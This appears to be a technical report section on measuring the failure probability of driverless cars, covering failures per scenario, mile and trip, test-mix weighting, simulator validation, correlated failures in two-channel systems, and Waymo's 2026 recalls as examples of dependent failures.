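A tester can run only concrete scenarios, on a track or in a simulator, because higher-level scenarios leave some values unspecified. The probability of failure per scenario (pfs) is the chance that the car fails on a concrete scenario drawn at random from those it meets in use. A logical scenario covers many concrete ones, so it has its own failure probability, which is weighted in the overall pfs by how often that kind of situation occurs.

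Zhao and colleagues use "failure" for whatever event the assessor is interested in. In their invented example, 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios give a pfs of 0.034. If the assessor had counted only crashes, the same scenarios would probably have produced no failures.

Deciding when a scenario starts takes precise rules. When another vehicle cuts into the driverless car's lane, the European Commission treats the scenario as starting once that vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane. It then uses the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet at constant speeds. With a speed difference of 60 km/h, the driverless car must avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, which cannot brake as hard, the threshold is 3.63 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72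 seconds beforehand.

A collision below the threshold doesn't break this rule, since the car had too little time to stop. The pedestrian rules also allow some collisions. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car that slows from 50 to 25 km/h before hitting a hidden pedestrian therefore passes, but anyone counting crashes per mile would record a failure. Two assessors can count different numbers of failures from the same events before they choose a denominator.

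The denominator is also uncertain, because following a lorry for a mile might count as one scenario or ten. If an analyst divides the same drives into twice as many scenarios, the pfs halves even though the car is no safer. Scenarios also overlap, as when a cyclist swerves while a van is pulling out. Zhao and colleagues describe miles of driving as a random sequence of concrete scenarios, but acknowledge that this ignores overlaps.

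### Converting between miles, trips and scenarios

Suppose that every mile has the same probability of failure and that no mile affects another. A trip of m miles succeeds only if all m miles do, so

pfd of a trip = 1 − (1 − pfm)^m

When failures are rare, the pfd of an m-mile trip is very nearly m × pfm. At one failure per million miles, a 5-mile trip has a pfd of about 0.000005 and a 20-mile trip about 0.00002. Trips of different known lengths therefore have different pfds, so their outcomes are not identically distributed and the i.i.d. assumption fails.

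An assessor can fix this by treating trip length as random. If half of a service's trips are 5 miles and half are 20, the average is 12.5 miles, and every trip has the same pfd of about 0.0000125 before its length is known. That figure holds as long as the mix of lengths stays the same. If the service starts running to an airport 30 miles away, its pfd per trip will rise even if the cars drive as well as before.

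Under these assumptions, the evidence is the same whether it is counted in miles or trips. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Divided into 5-mile trips, the same distance is 200,000 demands with a pfd of 0.000005 each, and the chance of completing them all is again 37%. Bishop and colleagues similarly note that if a fleet's size and pattern of use stay constant, trips, kilometres, hours on the road and calendar time are proportional to one another, so an assessor can express the same prediction in any of them. They regard the pfd as a step in the calculation, since the decision-maker wants to know the chance of an accident over a period such as the next year.

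Miles often differ in risk. Suppose that pulling out and dropping off passengers together cause four failures per million trips, and that the driving in between causes half a failure per million miles. A 5-mile trip then has a pfd of 6.5 in a million and a 20-mile trip 14 in a million, so the longer trip is only about twice as risky. The risk per mile is 1.3 in a million on the short trip and 0.7 in a million on the long one. Because the chance of failure is not constant per mile or per trip, the assessor needs two rates, one for each trip and one for each mile.

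The approximation m × pfm is also inaccurate when the events are common. If a car hands control to a human once every 50 miles on average, m × pfm for a 100-mile trip is 2, which is the average number of handovers. The probability of at least one is about 87%. In the conference version of their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues note that people often use "probability" and "rate" interchangeably, although a rate, such as disengagements per mile, has no upper limit and requires a different model.

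Converting a failure probability per scenario to a failure rate per mile requires the number of scenarios per mile, which varies greatly between roads. The table compares two hypothetical services, one in a dense city and one on motorways.

| | City service | Motorway service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios per mile | 20 | 2 |
| Average trip | 4 miles | 25 miles |
| Average speed | 15 mph | 60 mph |
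| Failures per million scenarios | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Failures per million miles | 2 | 0.8 |
| Failures per million trips | 8 | 20 |
| Failures per million hours | 30 | 48 |

The city service is four times safer per scenario and also safer per trip and per hour, but the motorway service is two and a half times safer per mile. All of these figures are correct, so a company could truthfully advertise whichever one favours it. A reader who has the city's pfs and the motorway's pfm can't tell which service is safer by any measure without the first three rows, which describe the exposure.

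### Units in current rules and standards

The EU's rules test the vehicle on scenarios, but their only overall numerical target is per hour. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative level for putting a system on the market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle creates no unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations.

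Comparing this target with the American rate for human drivers again requires assuming an average speed. At 30 mph, 10⁻⁷ per hour is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, less than a third of the American rate in 2013. At 9 mph, the two would be about equal. For half-hour trips, the European target is equivalent to one death in 20 million trips.

The scenarios in the EU rules include changing lanes, turning across traffic, entering and leaving a motorway, and passing a toll station. The manufacturer must add others that suit the places where the vehicle will operate. The scenarios cover normal situations, critical ones such as low sun blinding the cameras, and failures of the vehicle's own components. According to DGITM (2025), the transport directorate of the French government, about ten essential scenarios in the European and UN work are compulsory tests, and most of them are concrete. Because the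 authorities choose these scenarios instead of drawing them at random from real driving, passing them all gives no estimate of the pfs. A 2026 amendment takes the same approach to automated parking, and one of its recitals, reproduced by the Norwegian website Europalov, calls for validation "through selected scenarios".

The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles set no unit for counting demands. The UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to validate their systems by simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary in *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). *A New Global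 Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, noted that the draft prescribed no single performance metric. In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

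S&P Global reported that the UN rules require a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A manufacturer could try to meet this standard by comparing the vehicle's crashes per mile with those of human drivers, or by showing in each scenario that a competent person would have done no better. A car might pass one comparison and fail the other. For example, it might handle every listed scenario as well as a person and still crash more often per mile because it gets into difficult situations that a person would have anticipated.

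The international standards also work mainly with scenarios. ISO 34502 gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate safety during product development. According to its scope in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the framework covers limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the way people interact with the system. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera mistaking a white lorry for the sky. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It leaves the manufacturer to set and justify a numerical target, which may be in hours or distance driven.

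Zhao and colleagues proposed the pfs in 2025 without claiming that it is the best unit. They ask whether a figure per trip or per mission would be better, and what pfs would be acceptable. They answer that the choice depends on how the data for a particular vehicle are collected, including whether its scenarios are i.i.d. and whether the pfs stays constant while the assessor gathers them. They also ask whether accident statistics for human drivers could supply a threshold per scenario. That would be difficult because hardly anyone records the pedestrians who step out and come to no harm, although the police record those who are hit.

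## How the mix of demands determines the probability

Even when an assessor has settled on the scenario as the unit, a car does not have one fixed pfs, because the figure depends on how often the car meets each kind of scenario. Zhao and colleagues calculate it by dividing the scenarios into classes, such as following a lorry or turning across traffic, and adding the classes together:

pfs = Σ (share of scenarios in the class) × (pfs within the class)

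The table applies this to an invented car.

| Class | Share of scenarios | Pfs within the class | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary driving | 0.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Busy junctions | 0.099 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rare, difficult situations | 0.001 | 10⁻² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All scenarios | 1 | | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ |

The rare class makes up one scenario in a thousand but causes 84% of the failures. If its share doubles to 0.002 and the share of ordinary driving falls by the same amount, the pfs nearly doubles, to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, even though the software is unchanged. Making the car ten times safer in ordinary driving would lower the pfs by only 7%.

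An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which a car may drive but not how often each one occurs, so two services with the same ODD can have different probabilities of failure per scenario (pfs). *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of one car in one city in two seasons, in which, for illustration, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse. If the car fails on ten in a million adverse scenarios and one in a million of the others, its pfs is 2.3 in a million in winter and 1.8 in a million in summer.

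### When the test mix differs from the real one

A tester who draws scenarios at random from real use does not need to know the share of each class of demand, because each class turns up in roughly its proper proportion and the fraction of failures estimates the pfs directly. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, say that the number of tests for each class should be proportional to how often the class occurs. They also derive a way to calculate a confidence bound when the profile in use differs from the one in testing.

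A mismatch can cause a large error. If a company tests the car in the table only by day, and the rare situations occur only at night, it will measure a pfs of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, less than a sixth of the true value. Further daytime testing would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose measuring the mismatch between the mix of conditions in tests and the mix in real use. Their example describes each scenario by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, with two values for each, which gives 32 categories. One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share in the tests and its share in real use. At a distance of 0.05,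 the share of any group of categories in the tests is within five percentage points of its share in real use. Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the researchers infer them from a limited number of observations and report the distance as a range.

A small distance does not guarantee an accurate pfs. In the table above, moving 0.001 of the scenarios from ordinary driving to the rare class gives a distance of only 0.001 but nearly doubles the pfs. Moving 0.05 from ordinary driving to busy junctions raises the pfs by 4%, although the distance is fifty times greater. The distance is most useful to an assessor who also knows roughly where the car is likely to fail.

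The shares that affect the pfs most are also the hardest to measure, because those classes are rare. Among 10,000 observed scenarios, a class with a share of 0.001 would appear about ten times on average, but it could easily appear anywhere from four to sixteen times. From that uncertainty alone, the car's pfs could be anywhere between about 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

Correcting for a mismatch also requires records of the conditions of each demand. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a log for a safety monitor that would record the software version and the driving conditions at each decision, such as an urban junction with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. In their example, 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions include two false alarms and two missed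 hazards. A cruder log might show only the total of four failures. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor with such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

### Testing hard cases more often than they occur

Most scenarios sampled at random are easy driving, so a tester needs about ten million of them to test the rare class 10,000 times. Testers can instead run a much higher proportion of hard cases than the car would meet and then correct the estimate for the difference, which statisticians call importance sampling.

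When a test samples whole classes in different proportions from those in operation, the weighted sum corrects the estimate. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 scenarios from each class in the table and sees 100 failures, all in the rare class. The raw failure rate is 100 in 30,000, about 280 times the true pfs. Multiplying the rare class's failure rate of 0.01 by its share of 0.001 gives 10⁻⁵, its correct contribution to the pfs.

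The same correction works for single scenarios. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use and Q(x) is the probability that the tester picks it, each failure on x counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure. For example, a failure on a scenario that the tester picks 100 times as often as it occurs in real use counts as a hundredth of a failure. Q(x) must be above zero for every scenario in which the car might fail. The estimate also becomes erratic if the tester rarely picks common scenarios, because one failure may then count as a hundred.

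Under the test plan in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), testers choose extra scenarios in proportion to the square root of each scenario's weight. A scenario with 1/10,000 the weight of another therefore gets 1/100 as many tests. The plan also sets a minimum number of tests for each group of scenarios. By its formula, estimating the success rate in one group to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests.

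Reweighting doesn't remove the need to test easy driving. After 10,000 ordinary scenarios without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the pfs in that class is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplied by the class's share of 0.9, this bound allows a contribution of up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than twenty times the car's actual pfs. In the conference keynote *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) says that scenario-based testing assumes without justification that passing difficult scenarios is enough. He also asks how much risk remains if the people who list the difficult scenarios miss an important one.

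The method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) fits the weights to recordings of human driving, for example of cars cutting in. The weights therefore reflect the mix of demands that human drivers meet, but a driverless car that leaves longer gaps might have more cars cut in front of it.

### Why coverage gives no probability

Testers often decide when to stop by measuring coverage, which is the proportion of the listed situations that they have tested at least once. Coverage does not measure how often each situation occurs, so testers cannot calculate a pfs from it.

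Suppose one car fails on 1% of ordinary driving scenarios and another fails on 1% of rare scenarios. If a tester runs ten scenarios from each class on each car, coverage is 100% for both, and each car has a 90% chance of passing every test. But the first car has a pfs of 0.009, which is 900 times the second car's pfs of 0.00001.

Coverage also depends on how the tester divides continuous quantities into bands. Tests at 25, 35 and 45 km/h cover every speed band between 20 and 50 km/h if the bands are 10 km/h wide, but only half of them if the bands are 5 km/h wide. Zhao and colleagues cite this arbitrariness as one reason to doubt coverage as a rule for when to stop testing.

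Getting a probability from passed tests requires a further assumption. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* treats each pass as evidence about similar cases, such as a cut-in at a slightly different speed. The estimated chance of a hidden failure in an untested case is lower when more similar cases have passed and when the case is easier. The method sorts cases into five risk levels, from trivial to infeasible, and uses different constants for each, so its final figure depends on those constants as well as on the test results.

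### Scenario tests compared with miles driven

Scenario tests might still be the better way to find faults and so make a car safer, which is a different purpose from estimating a pfs. Zhao and colleagues examined this with a model from *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998). In the model, a single fault causes all of the car's failures. If testing reveals the fault, the developers remove it completely and introduce no new ones. The expected pfs after testing is therefore the original pfs, q, multiplied by the probability that the tests miss the fault.

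Mile-based testing amounts to drawing scenarios at random from real use. If a fault causes failure in a fraction q of those scenarios and is fixed once found, the expected probability of failure per scenario (pfs) after t scenarios is q(1 − q)^t. In scenario-based testing, the tester divides the t tests equally among n classes of scenarios. If the fault lies within one class, and each test in that class reveals it with probability d, the expected pfs is q(1 − d)^(t/n).

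The table compares the two for a fault with a pfs of 10⁻⁵, using 10,000 tests and 20 classes.

| | Fault in a class with a share of 0.001 | Fault in a class with a share of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that one test in the class reveals it | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Chance that 10,000 random scenarios reveal it | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Chance that 500 tests in each class reveal it | 99.3% | 1.0% |

Scenario-based testing does better when the class containing the fault has a share far below 1/n (5% here), because random driving would rarely reach that class. When the share is far above 1/n, mile-based testing does better because dividing the tests equally among the classes wastes tests on the others. If the fault is spread evenly over all the classes, scenario-based testing does better only if its test cases trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

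The comparison assumes that every test costs the same. But simulating a scenario is much cheaper than driving it on the road, so a tester with a fixed budget could run many more scenarios in simulation. This favours scenario-based testing.

When a car has several faults, the testing method that finds the most of them may not produce the safest car, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Frankl and colleagues give examples, but they measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures. A rare fault that kills people may deserve attention before a common one that dents bumpers.

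Software engineers were already arguing about this in the 1990s. Developers who used a method called Cleanroom generally skipped the search for bugs and relied on operational testing. Beizer, a critic of the method, said it led to "false confidence". Frankl and colleagues found that neither side had established its case empirically.

### Checking a simulator against the road

Most scenario testing takes place in simulators, so it estimates the pfs in the simulated world. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether a simulator gives nearly the same estimate as road testing. They compare their invented sample of 500 road scenarios, which gave a pfs of 0.034, with 2,000 simulated scenarios with 45 near misses, a rate of 0.0225. They require a probability of at least 95% that the two estimates differ by less than 0.02. Allowing for random variation in both samples, the probability is 83%, so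 the simulator fails the check.

Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near misses, raises the probability to 91%, which is still too low. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios just passes. The tester can then run 50,000 scenarios on it. These produce 1,415 near misses, a rate of 0.0283 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0269 to 0.0298.

That narrow interval applies to the failure rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios on their own are compatible with a failure rate from about 0.018 to 0.050, and more simulation can narrow that range only if separate evidence shows that the simulator is accurate. The tolerance of 0.02 is also more than half the measured road rate.

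The check works poorly when failures are rare. If the car's real pfs is 1.19 × 10⁻⁵, there is a 99.4% chance that 500 road scenarios will contain no failures. A simulator that can never produce a failure would then agree perfectly with the road results. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation breaks down in this situation and that a small road sample may lead to certifying an inaccurate simulator. They want to combine the test results with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development, but leave the method for future work.

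A simulator can also get the total number of failures right but the individual failures wrong. It might miss every collision with a pedestrian and report an equal number of false collisions on motorways. Its overall pfs would then be correct, but it would be wrong if the car moved to a city with more pedestrians. Zhao and colleagues consider missed hazards much worse than false ones and would like a version of the check that treats them differently. In his keynote, Popov calls missed accidents a particular problem for simulators and says it is unclear what the EU's required comparison with real driving should include.

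### Popov's criticism of a single pfm

Mile-based testing avoids the simulator problem, but the usual analysis combines all the miles into one pfm. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that this ignores the difference between, for example, an empty motorway and a city street in the rain. He proposes a multivariate model that divides the ODD into operating conditions and estimates each condition's pfm and share of the miles.

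His example has five conditions and five cars, each of which drives 100 miles without an accident. The accident probabilities are far higher than those of real cars, which makes the effect easier to see. The starting beliefs about the shares carry as much weight as 100 miles of earlier driving, so the cars' 500 new miles easily outweigh them.

| Condition | Share before | New miles | Share after | Expected pfm before | Expected pfm after |
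| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 127 | 22.8% | 0.0066 | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 123 | 22.2% | 0.0025 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 109 | 24.8% | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 76 | 17.7% | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% | 65 | 12.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| All | 100% | 500 | 100% | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |

The expected pfm falls in every condition because there were no accidents. But the overall expected pfm rises by about 7%, because the most dangerous condition was more than twice as common as expected. A model with a single pfm cannot account for this change in the mix of conditions. Before the drive, the confidence that the pfm is at most 0.003 is 82%. Afterwards, it rises to 91% with a single pfm but falls to 76% with the multivariate model.

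Popov also criticises conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which takes the few prior beliefs an assessor can justify and reports the lowest confidence consistent with them. He gives its result as 93%, higher than the result from either of the other models. That calculation is too generous, because it treats the 82% prior belief in a pfm of at most 0.003 as a belief in a pfm of exactly 0.001. Under the least favourable assumption this belief allows, the result stays at 82%. This is still above 76%, so Popov's main point still holds: CBI's caution about prior beliefs cannot make up for a model that leaves out the operating conditions.

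Defenders of a single pfm reply that the test conditions are typical and that future driving will resemble them. If so, they are right, because a random sample already contains each condition in the right proportion. Popov considers this similarity hard to justify and even harder to enforce. He concedes that the average mix may be stable in a large fleet, but not early in deployment.

His own result also depends on treating the 500 miles as evidence about normal use. If engineers had deliberately sent the cars into condition 1, the miles would not show how common that condition is. With the original shares unchanged, the expected pfm would fall from 0.0023 to 0.0020, and the accident-free drive would be evidence of safety after all. An assessor using either model therefore needs to know whether the test miles are a fair sample of future driving, but the multivariate model lets the assessor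 correct the shares if they are not.

The multivariate model also makes a questionable assumption, that the conditions are separate, so safe miles on a motorway provide no evidence about city streets. Popov acknowledges that one fault may cause accidents in several conditions. A single pfm makes the opposite assumption and counts each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition at once. The truth probably lies between the two, but Popov leaves estimating the dependence between conditions for later work.

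Popov extends the model to individual cars in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025). The extended model estimates the pfm in each condition from the whole fleet's data, and the share of miles in each condition from the car's own driving. In the example, one car drives 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1 and another drives 45. If those proportions are taken at face value, their expected pfms are about 0.0018 and 0.0032, even though the cars are identical. A manufacturer could then warn or recall only the cars whose owners drive mostly in dangerous conditions. All of this remains hypothetical. Popov searched American, British and German accident databases for suitable data, but none seemed detailed enough.

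### Why the pfds of two channels cannot be multiplied

The mix of demands also affects protection systems with two channels, either of which can do the job alone. As at Sizewell B, multiplying the channels' pfds gives the system's pfd only if the channels fail independently, and a mix of easy and hard demands can make their failures dependent.

Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each of two channels fails on 10% of the hard demands and never on the others. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. On a hard demand, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the pair fails on 0.01 × 0.01 of all demands, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the two pfds would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

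The channels in this example don't influence each other at all. Given a particular demand, their failures are independent, but one channel's failure is a sign that the demand is hard, which makes the other more likely to fail too. The general formula is

pfd of the pair = (pfd of A × pfd of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Here it is 0.000099, which accounts for almost all of the pair's pfd. Doubling the share of hard demands would double the pair's pfd.

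*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the idea that demands vary in difficulty. It also suggests that testing may make each channel more reliable but the two channels more alike. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, say that both experiments and theory have shown the assumption of independence to be completely unrealistic, even when separate teams write the two programs. They add that researchers have found no simple upper limit for the correlation.

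Even a small doubt about independence can greatly increase the expected pfd of a pair of channels. Suppose each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, and an assessor is 90% confident that the pair's pfd is no higher than the product, 10⁻⁶. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the pair is no better than a single channel. The expected pfd could then be as high as 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁴. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, develops bounds for assessors in this position.

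The safest approach is to test the pair as a whole, but also recording each channel's failures can add some information. Littlewood and colleagues consider two channels with known pfds of 0.001 and 0.0005, and assume at first that every pfd for the pair from 0 to 0.0005 is equally likely. In 10,000 demands, the first channel fails ten times and the second five times, but they never fail together. An assessor who knows only that the pair never failed can be 95% sure that its pfd is below 0.00029. With the channel records, the bound falls to 0.00018.

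The records can also make the system look less reliable. If neither channel fails in the 10,000 demands, the median estimate of the pair's pfd rises from 0.00025 to 0.00042. Given their known pfds, the channels should have failed about 15 times between them. A record with no failures is more likely if both channels tend to fail on the same few demands, so the assessor has to give more weight to the possibility of joint failures.

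## When successive demands can be treated as independent and identically distributed

Demands can differ greatly in difficulty and still be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). If someone repeatedly draws a ball from a bag of 1,000, one of them black, and each time puts it back and shakes the bag, every draw has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the black ball, and no draw affects another. Likewise, when a system's demands come at random from its operational profile, each one has the same probability of failure before it arrives, the pfd.

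Successive demands are dependent when a condition that affects failure persists from one demand to the next. Suppose that a robotaxi service runs one trip in ten in rain, and that its cars fail on ten in a million wet trips and one in a million dry ones. The average pfd is 1.9 in a million. If the weather on each trip were independent of the weather on the others, the trips would be i.i.d. with that pfd. But rain lasts for hours, and a failed trip has a 53% chance of having been wet. If the next trip has the same weather, its probability of failure is 0.53 × 10 + 0.47 × 1, or about 5.7 in a million, which is three times the average.

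An assessor who knows nothing about the weather would give each of these trips the same pfd of 1.9 in a million, so the trips are still identically distributed, but they are no longer independent. An assessor who knows the weather would treat them as independent but with two different pfds. The trips are not a Bernoulli process in either case.

Every cause of dependence that Littlewood and Strigini list in their 1997 guidelines makes a run more likely to fail if the previous run failed, so failures tend to cluster.

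### Five conditions

A series of demands is close to a Bernoulli process if five conditions hold.

One demand must not leave the system in a worse state for the next. A program that keeps data in memory between demands may corrupt the data when it fails, and later runs then start from the corrupted values. A failure may also be the first visible sign of earlier corruption. Either way, more failures are likely until somebody resets the program. Keeping data between demands is acceptable if the data does not affect the chance of failure.

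Independence also requires that the circumstances that cause one demand to fail do not persist into the next. Control software reads physical quantities that change gradually, so its inputs follow what Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, call a "trajectory". Suppose a program mishandles temperatures between 300 and 302 degrees, and the temperature rises by 0.1 degrees per cycle. Once the temperature enters that band, the program fails about 20 times in a row. If the temperature is in the band for one cycle in 10,000 on average, the pfd per cycle is 0.0001, but after a failed cycle the next one has a 95% chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini describe a weaker form of the same effect. Some situations are hard for programmers to handle correctly, so a failure suggests that the system has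 entered a difficult region where there may be other faults. Overload can also persist, since a computer that misses a deadline because it has too much to do will probably still be overloaded a moment later.

Demands on different copies of a system may not be independent if a single event, such as a storm or a closed road for a fleet of cars, places demands on several copies at once. The copies may also affect each other directly, as when one stopped car blocks the car behind it.

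The system and its operational profile must stay the same throughout. A software update or a move to a new city may change the pfd, and carrying evidence across such a change is a separate problem. Slow changes matter too. Littlewood and Strigini mention spacecraft whose failure rate varies with age or with astronomical phenomena. They advise testers either to make every run long enough to include the variation or to treat its cause as an input.

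Finally, an assessor must count a burst of failures as one event. If bursts are far apart, their starting points behave like a Poisson process even though the individual failures do not. Bondavalli and colleagues point out that the controlled equipment can usually tolerate a short burst of errors, so an assessor has to define failure over several successive cycles. Suppose the equipment in the temperature example survives three bad commands in a row but not four. If cycles were independent, the chance of four failures in a row would be one in 10¹⁶. But the temperature enters the band about once in 200,000 cycles, and each entry causes a fatal burst.

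Perfect independence would require every factor that might affect the outcome to take unrelated values in any two runs. Littlewood and Strigini call this overkill. In principle, only the factors that trigger the program's actual faults matter, but nobody knows which factors those are, because nobody knows what faults the program contains.

### Reactor shutdowns

Reactor protection comes close to meeting all five conditions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, say that the i.i.d. assumption makes sense for systems that face rare demands and whose state and surroundings are reset between demands. For example, a pump failure in March has no bearing on a pipe leak in November, because by then the software has cleared its memory and the plant has returned to normal operation.

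Testers make demands i.i.d. by drawing them at random and resetting the system between them, so any doubts about the assumption are about real operation. If a fitter repairs a pump badly and it fails again two weeks later, the sensor readings will be nearly the same both times. A program that mishandles those readings will fail twice, so an assessor would do better to count the two events as one. A grid failure can also force several reactors to shut down within minutes of each other. This hardly affects a claim about one plant, which still faces one demand, but it matters to anyone who combines the records of all the plants in a region.

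### Telephone calls

Calls through a telephone exchange are much harder to treat as independent. Littlewood and Strigini work through this case for a tester who runs an exchange under real or simulated traffic and counts each call as a demand. They find four problems:

- Each call changes the exchange's records, so it can affect how the exchange handles the next call.
- An event in one area may bring a surge of calls to that area, so one call to a destination makes more calls to it likely.
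- Exchanges in different places receive different mixtures of calls.
- Calls cause other calls, as when somebody passes on news.

Taken strictly, these problems would require testers to treat a whole period of operation as one demand, and to sample periods at random from every place that has an exchange. Littlewood and Strigini describe how testers justify an approach that takes much less work. The details of one call, such as the number dialled, are unlikely to change the chance that the next call fails. Any effects that do matter probably fade quickly, so calls far apart in time are independent for practical purposes. Testers can represent a surge as a separate sub-profile, a mix of demands for one mode of operation, assuming that the calls in it are otherwise ordinary. If differences such as the local area code have no effect on failures, a few sub-profiles can represent all the locations.

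These arguments hardly reduce the total running time needed to support a reliability claim. But they save the work of setting up each run and specifying every load condition, because a long stretch of traffic produces most short-term variations by itself.

Each argument is an assumption about a particular exchange and can be wrong. Area codes may matter after all, for instance if the software handles two-digit and three-digit codes differently. Testers can check some assumptions by experiment and others by reading the design, for example to confirm that the software overwrites a call's data when the call ends. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people often make such assumptions without noticing.

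### Robotaxi trips

The arguments that work for telephone calls are weaker for driving. A storm can affect trips all day, whereas a call's effects on an exchange may fade within minutes. Location can also greatly affect a car's performance, while an area code seldom affects an exchange's. One trip can even affect the next, since a camera lens that gets muddy will still be dirty when the next trip starts. The best-documented examples of dependence come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

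Roadworks provide the clearest case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes 13 cars that drove into construction areas on three days. One entered a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

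In June, Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software in the 3,871 affected vehicles. In November, three of its cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

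An assessor who counts trips would record three failures at Burlingame, but all three came from one chance event, a road closure that the software handled badly. While the closure stayed in place, any car that arrived with the same software and map was likely to make the same mistake. A shared map can also prevent failures across a whole fleet, and part of Waymo's remedy was to identify planned construction zones better in advance.

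Bad weather also affects many cars together. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed down for a flooded road with a 40 mph limit but did not stop. Waymo responded by restricting where and when its whole fleet could drive, using weather controls and map changes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On 18 November several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco during one storm, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later it stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

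That decision makes the trips dependent in another way, because failures on some trips determine which later trips take place. Withdrawing the cars in storms makes the remaining trips safer on average. It also leaves less evidence about how the cars perform in storms, which would matter if the company later resumed driving in them.

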